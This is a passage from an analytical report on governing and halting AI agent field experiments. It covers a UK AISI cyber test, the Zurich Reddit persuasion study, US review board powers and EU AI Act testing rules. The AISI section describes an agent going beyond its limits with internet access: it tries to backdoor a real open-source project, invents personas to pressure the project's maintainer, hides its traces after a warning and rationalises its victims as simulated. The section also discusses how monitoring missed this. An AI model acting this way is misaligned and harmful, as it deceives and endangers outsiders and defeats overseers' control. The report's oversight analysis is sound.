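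Complaints could have worked much better here than with the emails. The lender knew how much the agent owed and when it was due, and objected before the deadline, while a person could still have sold some of the bets. But the complaints went to the agents, which treated them as an attack. An agent whose goal is to keep the money should not decide whether a creditor's complaint is legitimate.

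## The UK AI Security Institute's halted cyber tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a series of hacking exercises in July 2026. Unlike the organisers of the AI Village, it did not intend its agents to deal with the public. The exercises ran on simulated networks, but the agents also had internet access, and some used it to target real people and organisations. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but by then the activity had been going on for at least two days.

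### A capability test on the open internet

AISI was running a capability test, which measures the most a model can do by removing obstacles that an ordinary user would face. Such tests help AISI judge whether people could misuse new models for cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network called a cyber range, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking requests. Both were common practice in such tests.

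The test in effect became a field experiment once an agent acted on someone outside it. This was not an escape, unlike the incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July or the three Anthropic reported on 30 July. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) recounts that models broke out of an isolated test environment in the OpenAI incident. In the Anthropic incidents, a misconfiguration had left test machines online.

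AISI ran the agents on virtual machines that isolated them from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out, but the public had no comparable protection. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted access and missing filters. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. It could hardly have predicted the particular attack, but it could have foreseen that a persistent agent with internet access might use that access for more than downloads.

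The test compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, went out of bounds in about one run in five. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In that run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

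AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and because people were vigilant. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it on an isolated system. According to Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical report, the agent briefly had access to that system. A stopping rule that required proven harm would not have ended this run, so a rule for attacks of this kind has to end the run when the agent attempts one.

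### At least two days to notice, an hour to stop

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned activity begins |
| During the worst run | A member of the public warns that the code is malicious |
| 28 July, morning | AISI's security monitoring flags unusual data leaving a test system |
| Within minutes | The team running the test starts reviewing the agent's activity |
| Within one hour of the alert | AISI has terminated all runs and isolated the machines |
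| Later that day | AISI disables access to the tested models for all users and briefs the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report, having notified GitHub and contacted other affected parties |

The first unsanctioned action occurred on 25 July and the alert came on the morning of 28 July, so detection took between 48 and 84 hours. The technical report's timeline of the worst run covers only 34.5 of those hours, which The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) gives as 34.

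Response time is the time between that discovery and the end of the run, which here was an hour at most. Stopping the runs immediately after the alert would have shortened the activity by no more than about 2%, while halving the detection delay would have shortened it by at least a day. An emergency switch reduces only the response time, so a team that practises using one but has nobody watching the agents is working on the smaller part of the problem. The number of people exposed depends on the sum of the detection delay and the response time.

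The public warning could have shortened the delay, but it did not reach anyone at AISI. The person who gave it had no way of knowing that a British government institute was running the account. The agent could read the warning, and it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and used one of its invented identities to vouch for the code. Complaints in the AI Village also went to the agents they were about, but those agents had identified themselves as AI. Including an organiser's address in an agent's messages does not help when the agent uses a false identity, because the agent can leave the address out. The team running the agent has to watch for replies itself or give a contact in advance to the websites the agent can reach.

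AISI was right to stop all the runs instead of only the one that set off the alert. One agent had left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. If AISI had ended only the first agent's run, another agent could have continued its work.

After the runs ended, material that could mislead people was still on the internet. At some point in the week before publication, AISI worked with GitHub to remove it and notify the users the model had dealt with. For anyone who had received a message from an invented person, the deception continued after the runs ended, until that notice arrived. A team could shorten this third interval by drafting the notice before the run and keeping an up-to-date list of everyone its agents contact.

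### Why nothing fired sooner

AISI gives several reasons for the delay and for the agent's behaviour. The institute had general security monitoring, which looks for unusual traffic on its systems, but nobody had built a monitor to follow this test as it ran. The agent set off the alert only because it sent data out by an unusual route while trying to get round a restriction. An agent that deceived the same maintainer over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

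Software could have applied a simpler rule that paused a run when an agent first registered an account on a public website. The agents needed the internet to download tools, so they had no reason to register accounts or send messages. The rule would have required no judgement about an agent's motives, and it would have caused few false alarms, since legitimate work on the challenge hardly ever requires a new account.

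Reading a sample of the runs would probably have worked as well, though more slowly. If staff had picked five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs at random, they would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one of the nine bad ones. The runs are long, but a language model can do a first reading. After the incident, AISI went through all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert review. It then searched older tests for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

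AISI also had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to the summary of the technical report in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute had thought such instructions unnecessary for models already trained to respect limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the problem worse by leading the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

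A later experiment suggests how much an instruction might have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run at AISI, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They used a simulator with no internet access, so the model couldn't affect anyone. Mythos 5 continued from a summary of its earlier work, much as the AI Village's agents continue from condensed notes. They added 16 clarifications to the summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in 3 of 25.

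A direct prohibition therefore worked far better than information about the victim. It still failed 12% of the time, and at that rate nine runs would have about a two in three chance of producing at least one attack. That rate may overstate how often an instruction given at the start would fail, because in the replay the model had already planned the attack and the prohibition appeared in its notes, not its original instructions. Even so, an instruction can only supplement a network block.

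The remaining reason is that AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. All its other evaluations already had finer network controls. It would be better for permission for internet access to lapse whenever a new model is added to the test, so that someone has to grant it again. A yearly review would have been little use because models change so quickly.

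### Conditions for starting again

AISI promised three changes in its August report. It would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges and require a justification for any internet access. It would introduce monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It would also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

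These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but they are not yet conditions for resuming. The August report does not state which changes AISI had to finish before agents could use the internet again, how it would know they worked, or who had to approve the restart. By contrast, the athletes' trial had rules set in advance for who could lift a suspension, and the European guideline on first drug trials calls for conditions to be set beforehand.

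On 1 October, AISI published an update on its recent security changes and the work that remained. Some kinds of testing had clearly gone ahead before then, since on 28 September it released results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from a new evaluation. In this evaluation, a language model simulates the internet by generating a reply to each of the agent's actions, so the agent can attempt the same kind of attack without reaching a real maintainer.

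Restarting with simulations protects the public completely but makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of these runs that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently from how it would on the real internet. An institute that never went beyond simulations could end up knowing little about how the newest models act among real people. This is a reason to restore internet access in stages, starting with downloads from a few approved sites, and to make each stage depend on a check that someone can fail. AISI's three promises could become conditions like these:

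| Change promised in August | A condition that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Finer network controls | A tester inside the range tries 50 sites that are not on the approved list and reaches none of them |
| Real-time monitoring | The new monitor reads the ten July runs as if they were live and flags each within ten minutes of its first unsanctioned action |
| Better test design | A person, or an agent with no internet access, solves every task by the intended route |

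The numbers are only illustrative, and the monitoring test is weaker than it looks. A monitor that catches 80% of such runs would still pass a ten-run test about 11% of the time, and one that catches 90% would pass about 35% of the time. The monitor's designers will also have studied the July runs closely, so someone outside the design team should add cases the designers have not seen.

The argument against demanding conditions for resuming safety tests is that a pause can also harm the public. Developers may release a model while a government institute rebuilds its network, and the public then gets a model that fewer people have examined. This argument has force, but it mainly supports resuming the simulated and offline tests quickly. It doesn't show that the next run needs an open connection to other people's projects.

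It is harder to settle who should decide on a restart at AISI than at a company. The institute belongs to a government department and has no product to sell, so the worry about commercial motives at Rennes and Andon Labs does not apply. But it designed, halted and investigated the test itself, and the August report gives no outsider a say in the restart. Researchers who believe their work protects the public may find it especially hard to keep that work suspended.

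An outside review could provide some of the missing independence. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, conduct one, and that the two were still settling its scope. By the time Järviniemi and colleagues reported in October, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR. A search up to early December 2026 found no published findings from the review. METR can work faster than this, since it and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a brief investigation of the OpenAI incident 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it. A review that arrives after testing has resumed can still correct mistakes, but it can't be a condition for resuming. A team that wants to make it one needs to agree the reviewer, the scope and access to the logs before the first run.

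### When the agent calls its victims simulated

During the July run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, it was an understandable one, because much of the agent's environment was simulated and nobody had told it where the simulation ended. One could then argue that it never set out to harm anyone, and a team might be tempted not to count the episode against a threshold.

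The replays make this excuse hard to accept. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the number of clarifications in the summary, then let the model continue its task and separately asked it about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its rate of attack did not fall. If a false belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them.

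The researchers also examined why Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated. It often cited signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers use one. In other answers it argued that a proper exercise would never depend on attacking an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. This argument is circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also gave that answer more often the longer it worked on the task, although the evidence had not improved.

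Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, though they admit that their evidence about training is indirect. Anthropic separately examined its own incidents and found a similar bias in Mythos 5, and in October it called the model's conduct in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports.

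These results call for caution because the replays were simulations, so a model that suspected as much was right. The researchers also had to rely on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they chose their actions. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering that a real person would be harmed. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

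The institute recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. It uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as its operators intend, including keeping to its limits. In a separate post, AISI (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

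That recommendation is about how to interpret tests, but the argument is stronger for a stopping rule, whose purpose is to protect third parties. The maintainer had to deal with the false identities whatever the model had concluded about them. A rule with an exception for sincere mistakes could also be defeated easily and unintentionally, since a model that reasons in this way will tend to form a mistaken belief whenever that belief would excuse its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The trigger should therefore depend on what the agent did, such as contacting a person or system that is not on an approved list, and not on the agent's explanation.

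Such a rule will sometimes pause a run in which the target really was simulated. These pauses do little harm, because the people who built the test know which parts of it are real and can settle the question in minutes. They should check this themselves rather than ask the agent.

The agent's explanation becomes useful when the team decides how to resume. In Anthropic's own incidents, the prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, so part of the remedy was to correct the network and the instructions. Mythos 5 attacked in the replays even after learning that the maintainer was real, so it should not get open internet access back just because its prompt is clearer.

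Switching to a newer model may reduce the risk, but the evidence is uncertain. In AISI's evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in about one run in 300. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion. A low rate in simulation could justify giving the newer model a first supervised run with limited internet access, but not removing the limits.

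## The Zurich experiment on Reddit and the powers of ethics committees

AISI designed, halted and investigated its own test. At a university, an ethics committee usually examines a study of human behaviour before it starts, so someone other than the researchers has at least seen the plan. In April 2024 a committee at the University of Zurich reviewed a study in which researchers would use AI-written comments to try to change people's minds on a forum of the discussion site Reddit. The committee gave sensible advice but could not enforce it. The study later ran for four months without the forum's users or moderators knowing.

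### Four months on r/changemyview

The forum r/changemyview has nearly four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers joined these debates through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

Their system was simpler than an AI agent, since it wrote one comment at a time and a person checked each one. The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. The software assigned each post to one of them at random. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on comments that had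 won deltas. For each post the system generated 16 replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. The generic version won deltas for 17% of its comments, the personalised version for 18% and the third for 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users.

Counts of the experiment's comments differ. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783. The researchers launched 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting 10 to 15 comments a day, which must be their combined rate if the totals are right.

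Unlike the AI Village's organisers in 2025, the Zurich team reviewed every message before it went out, as Willison acknowledges in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. But the reviewers let through comments in which the AI posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed a personal identity in 657 comments, or 43%, although many of the claims were as mild as working in tech.

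The researchers said in their defence that none of the comments argued for a harmful position. They seem to have checked the arguments and paid less attention to who was supposedly making them. A human check before posting catches only the kinds of harm the reviewer is looking for.

Users did not know about the study while it ran. The researchers falsely told the model that profiled these users that they had given informed consent and donated their data. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the prompt.

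### Advice the researchers could ignore

The application to the committee covered four studies, and only this one used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

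The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators later said they would have refused permission. Following the committee's advice would therefore have meant abandoning the study as designed. But the university says the committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead. In their draft, they still say the committee approved the study.

The team also changed the design after the review. The committee had considered arguments based on people's values, but the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again, according to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). The researchers had mentioned a provision that allows group applications before the details of each study are final. This may make planning easier, but the committee may then never see the version of a study that is run on the public.

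The lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before starting the experiment. The university says the researchers are therefore responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that her office did not know whether the university or individuals had conducted the research. Even a binding decision by the ethics committee might have been hard to enforce against someone the university no longer employed. To prevent this, ethics approval could lapse when the person responsible for a study leaves, so that the new employer has to review it.

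| When | Who could have stopped the study | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The ethics committee, by persuasion only | Made three recommendations |
| September 2024 | The university, by withdrawing its support when the lead researcher left | Nothing reported |
| When the design changed | The researchers | Did not return to the committee |
| First two weeks of posting | Reddit | Hid the posts of 21 accounts |
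| November 2024 to March 2025 | The researchers, who read every comment | Kept posting |
| From 17 March 2025 | The moderators, had the study still been running | Complained to the university, then told users on 26 April |

Reddit was the only outsider to interfere while the study was running. Losing 21 of 34 accounts in two weeks should have made the researchers pause and ask whether they had any right to be there, even if an automatic filter was responsible.

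The moderators asked the university to apologize publicly, conduct an internal review and advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the risks were minimal and that the university had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator, but that the committee could not prevent publication. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University (spelled "Sara" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) argued that the study had harmed the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are debating people. Checking comments one at a time would not have revealed this harm.

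After the moderators went public, Reddit banned all the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Public anger brought this about after a formal complaint had failed to, but it is a dangerous substitute for a committee with power. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that one of the researchers wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

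### What a US review board could have done

The American equivalent of an ethics committee is an institutional review board. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations on research with people, gives these boards powers that the Zurich committee lacked. Under eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, a board can suspend or terminate its approval if the researchers are not following its requirements or if the research has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. The board must give its reasons and promptly inform the investigator, the institution and the head of the government department concerned.

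A board can suspend approval without showing harm if the researchers have broken its requirements. It could have made compliance with the forum's rules a condition, and suspended approval after the first undisclosed comment. Investigators also need a board's approval before they change a study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard. Switching to personalised arguments without that approval would itself have justified a suspension.

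Johns Hopkins Medicine's *113.1 Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) also authorises a board chair or a designated official to suspend a study after certain events, so a suspension need not wait for the board's next meeting.

A US board might still have allowed a covert study, because boards can waive consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for a waiver. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform the subjects afterwards.

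The Zurich team had a reasonable case that the study would not work with consent, since people may react differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Studies with consent can come fairly close, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. This design still cannot show how people respond when they don't know they are in a study.

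The condition of minimal risk would have been harder to meet. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), thinks the study probably stopped being low-risk once the AI posed as a trauma therapist. She would have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. But she admits she might not have foreseen the AI's choice of identities.

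The regulations require institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting surprises like this, which they call "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". In guidance from 2007, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines these as problems that are unexpected, are at least possibly related to the research, and suggest a greater risk of harm than anyone had recognised. The harm can be economic or social, and it need not have happened yet. This definition suits agent experiments well because it could cover an agent attaching a charity's name to a false endorsement, or malicious code that a volunteer spots before it does harm.

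The recommended deadlines suit field experiments with AI agents less well. Investigators have one week after learning of a serious adverse event to report it, and two weeks for any other unanticipated problem. At about 14 comments a day, the Zurich accounts could have posted nearly 200 more comments in those two weeks.

Researchers must report risks to "others", but the board can suspend a study for harm only if the harm is to subjects. A board can work around this by including limits on harm to outsiders in its requirements. If an agent exceeds those limits, the board can suspend approval because the study has broken its requirements.

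### Approving a plan and watching a run

An ethics committee approves a plan, while a data monitoring board such as CAST's watches the results. A review board must make sure that a study includes adequate monitoring where appropriate, but HHS considers the board generally "not the appropriate entity to monitor research."

In Zurich, about seven months passed between the ethics committee's review and the experiment's first comment. A monitoring board could have found the invented identities almost at once. If 43% of comments used an invented identity, a random sample of five would have had a 94% chance of including at least one that did. The board would then have needed to know whether the plan allowed invented identities, so an ethics committee should decide that before the experiment starts.

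A monitoring board might also have asked whether the study had already answered its main question. At a success rate of 17%, the first 50 comments analysed would have won eight or nine deltas. An AI no better than ordinary users would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of winning eight or more. The researchers went on to analyse 478 comments. The extra data helped show that the third version was weaker than the others, but did little to establish whether personalisation works. Reliably detecting the small difference they found, 18.0% against 16.8%, would have taken roughly 16,000 comments in each group. A board could have told them that continuing would deceive many more people without answering this question.

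### People outside the rules

The HHS guidance covers research that the department conducts or supports. A company or non-profit that pays for its own experiment may therefore not need review under these rules, even if its agents interact with thousands of people. Sen and colleagues point out that review boards are much more common in North America than elsewhere.

A review may not protect everyone the agent reaches, either. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A person is also a human subject if the investigator holds identifiable private information about them for research. The Reddit users who received replies clearly met this definition, since the researchers profiled some of them and counted all the deltas they awarded.

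A charity worker who only received an email from the AI Village was probably not a subject, because the organisers were studying the agents. It is less clear whether the recipients of the Christmas emails were subjects, because the agents' success depended on their replies. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was almost certainly not a subject, because AISI was measuring the model's hacking ability. People can therefore lose the protection of the rules because nobody meant to study them.

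Sen and colleagues suggest borrowing from medical challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. Those trials need precautions to keep the infection from spreading beyond the volunteers. An agent experiment could apply the same principle by monitoring effects on everyone the agent contacts, whatever their legal status.

### Who else could stop a run

Governments can hold the power to stop an experiment, and the EU's AI Act gives them some of that power for real-world tests. Elsewhere, the most likely candidates to hold it are the platform, the model's developer, a funder or a board set up for the study.

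A platform can block an agent without the investigators' cooperation. It also has reason to protect all its users, whether or not they count as research subjects. According to Deccan Herald, Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. But 13 escaped the early bans, and Reddit did not know they belonged to one experiment. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts if it could detect them. A platform can protect only its own site, however. When Reddit blocked the AI Village's agents, they started emailing charities.

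The developer of a model can cut off an agent's access to the model wherever the agent is operating, and may already have grounds to do so. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policies require people to disclose automation to those who interact with it. But the Zurich researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and they could have run Meta's open-weight model without the company's help. A developer may also see only what the investigators tell the model, which in this case included a false statement about consent.

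Developers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic helped run Project Vend with its own model, so it could hardly have been an outside check on the experiment. Giving developers the final say over other people's tests would be worse, since a company could stop a study because the results embarrassed it. Developers are better suited to cutting off access in an emergency than to deciding whether a study should resume.

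A funder has the most influence before it pays. It could require a written stopping rule and an independent board, and keep those conditions in force if the researcher changes employers. The Common Rule already relies partly on this influence, because it applies to research that the government supports. But a funder rarely monitors a study day to day, and withholding the next payment will not stop accounts that are already posting. A company that funds its own experiment has no outside funder to impose such conditions.

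A board set up for the study could follow the agent across platforms and models, read its logs and consider harm to people outside the research. Organisations other than universities can also create such boards. For example, AISI's Research Assurance Board and an Oxford ethics committee both approved the study reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Members of an in-house board may share their employer's interests, so at least some should come from outside.

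Investigators would normally choose and pay the board, and they might pick people who are unlikely to object. A board would also be expensive for a small project, although several projects could share one. The Zurich case suggests that the board needs more power than a medical monitoring board, which only advises. Its members should be able to revoke the agent's access themselves, and the investigators should need their consent to restart. Since the members can't watch every message, software or staff on duty should be able to pause the agent before calling the board.

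## The EU AI Act's duty to suspend real-world tests

Under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority can order certain tests of AI systems to stop, whereas the ethics committee in Zurich could only advise. Companies running these tests must themselves suspend or end them after a serious incident. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its framework for testing among the public has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The framework covers only "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to hire or manage staff.

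Suppose the bicycle shop is in Lyon, and a start-up wants to test an agent there that sells helmets and snacks, screens applicants for a mechanic's job and draws up the staff rota. Under the Act, the start-up is the provider because it developed the agent, and the shop is the deployer because it uses the agent.

### What the start-up needs before it begins

The start-up must first send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the plan as a document that describes the test's objectives, methods, monitoring and conduct, where it takes place, how long it lasts and who is involved. The definition does not include a stopping rule, though an authority could ask for one before approving the plan.

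The remaining conditions appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which includes the changes made in 2026. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the start-up can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test could therefore begin without any official having read the plan. The test can last up to six months, and the start-up can extend it by another six without approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

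All participants must freely give informed consent beforehand, except in some law enforcement tests. The start-up must explain the test's purpose and any inconvenience it may cause (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61*), as well as the test's conditions and expected duration (Springlex, *Article 61*). A covert study like the one on Reddit could not meet these requirements.

Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask the start-up to delete their personal data immediately. The shop needs a person to assess applicants who refuse to deal with the agent, because otherwise refusing would rule them out for the job. Existing employees are in a more awkward position, because a mechanic may not feel free to refuse a request from his employer.

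The consent rules protect "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. A customer whose repair is late because the agent left the mechanic off the rota is probably not a subject, so the testers don't need her consent. American research rules have much the same gap.

Both the start-up and the shop must oversee the test through qualified people who have the training, capacity and authority to do it. A shop assistant who sees the agent misbehaving but has no authority to switch it off would not meet this requirement. However, Article 60 does not require the overseers to be independent of the companies.

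Finally, people must be able to reverse or disregard the agent's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is easy for a draft rota but harder for a job rejection, because the applicant may accept another job the next day. The safest way to comply would be to hold each rejection until a person reviews it.

### From an incident to a recall

In the third week, the shop's owner notices that the agent has been rejecting every applicant over 50 because of their age. Age discrimination in hiring is generally illegal in the EU, and this is probably a serious incident under the Act. Article 60 sets out what the start-up has to do:

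1. It reports the incident to the market surveillance authority.
2. It takes immediate measures to mitigate the problem. For example, it could remove the agent's ability to reject anyone and have a person reconsider the applications.
3. Failing that, it suspends the test until the mitigation is in place.
4. Otherwise it terminates the test.
5. After termination, it promptly recalls the system, using a procedure it has set up for the purpose. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system or taking it out of service. For an agent, this would mean cutting off its access to email, payments and staff records in every shop that has a copy.
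6. It notifies the authority of any suspension or termination, and of the test's final outcomes.

The start-up is also liable, under the ordinary EU and national rules, for damage it causes during the test.

This sequence puts mitigation before suspension, whereas the European guideline on first human trials of drugs calls for dosing to stop immediately after a serious reaction. The start-up could keep the agent running while it works on a repair, and Article 60 does not specify who judges whether the repair is good enough. Changing one line of the agent's instructions would arguably count as mitigation, even if the change did not work.

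Trying a remedy before pausing the test makes more sense for some of the other systems the Act covers. AI that helps run critical infrastructure might do more harm by stopping suddenly than by running for another hour under close supervision. An agent that screens job applications can be paused over a weekend without much harm. For the Lyon shop, it would be better to pause first and then decide on the remedy, which the Act allows but does not require.

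The start-up also decides when to restart. A suspension lasts until the mitigation is in place. The start-up must notify the authority of the suspension, but unlike the rules of the athletes' trial, Article 60 does not require it to ask permission to resume. Its duties to report and mitigate begin only when somebody identifies the incident. If the owner reads the rejections once a month, the agent could turn away older applicants for four weeks without the start-up breaching either duty, though the authority might well ask why it approved such weak monitoring.

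### When the authority steps in

The market surveillance authority can check the start-up's account by demanding information and inspecting the test without warning, on site or remotely. Under Article 76, it can then suspend the test, terminate it or require the start-up and the shop to change any aspect of it.

The authority can act after learning of a serious incident from the provider or from "any third party", so a rejected applicant could report one directly. It can also act without an incident if it has grounds to think that the conditions for testing or consent are not met. It would have such grounds if the agent had interviewed even one applicant who did not know about the test. This second power is more useful because an official can check for a missing consent form much sooner than for an injury.

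Article 76 allows the authority to intervene but does not require it to, and sets no deadline. A decision applies only in the authority's own country. If the start-up were running the same test in Turin, the French authority would have to send its reasons to its Italian counterpart, and the test there could continue until the Italian authority acted. The authority must also give the start-up its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision.

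Since the 2026 amendments, the authority is sometimes the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. If Anthropic ran the Lyon shop with an agent built on Claude, the AI Office would be in charge, whereas the French authority would be if the start-up ran it with the same agent. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of the AI Office's cases can ask it to investigate, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is two-thirds of a six-month test.

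It is unclear whether any authority had suspended a test by early December 2026. The powers were then only four months old, and Article 76 does not require authorities to publish their decisions.

### Which harms count as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
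- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The table applies this definition to lies, promises and losses like those in the earlier bicycle shop examples. It assumes the Act covers everything the agent does.

| What the agent does | Serious incident? | Why |
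|---|---|---|
| Says a used frame has never cracked, without knowing; the frame holds | No | None of the listed harms follows |
| Says the same; the frame breaks and the rider is badly hurt | Yes | The lie leads indirectly to serious harm to health |
| Tells applicants over 50 that an open job is filled | Probably | Age discrimination infringes a fundamental right |
| Guarantees a repair by Friday that the shop cannot do | No | A late repair is not a listed harm |
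| Promises a job that does not exist; the applicant resigns from his old one | Probably not | Lost wages are not clearly harm to property |
| Sends a club's €600 deposit to a fraudster | Almost certainly not | Even if money counts as property, the harm is hardly "serious" |

The first two rows describe the same lie, and whether it meets the definition depends on what happens to the frame, perhaps months after the test has ended. The definition may be adequate for deciding what to report to a regulator, but it works badly as the trigger for a stopping rule. Mythos 5's attack during the AISI test would probably not have qualified, because the maintainer refused its code.

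Some of the answers are uncertain because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined in the Act. The item on fundamental rights, for instance, does not contain the word "serious", although the other three do. Read literally, the definition would cover a single unlawful rejection but not a hundred broken promises to customers. Someone could argue that lying to customers also infringes fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions consumer protection, but that would stretch the definition a long way.

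*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) invited comments on how to apply the reporting rules. The final guidance could narrow or widen several of the answers in the table, but a search in December 2026 found no final version.

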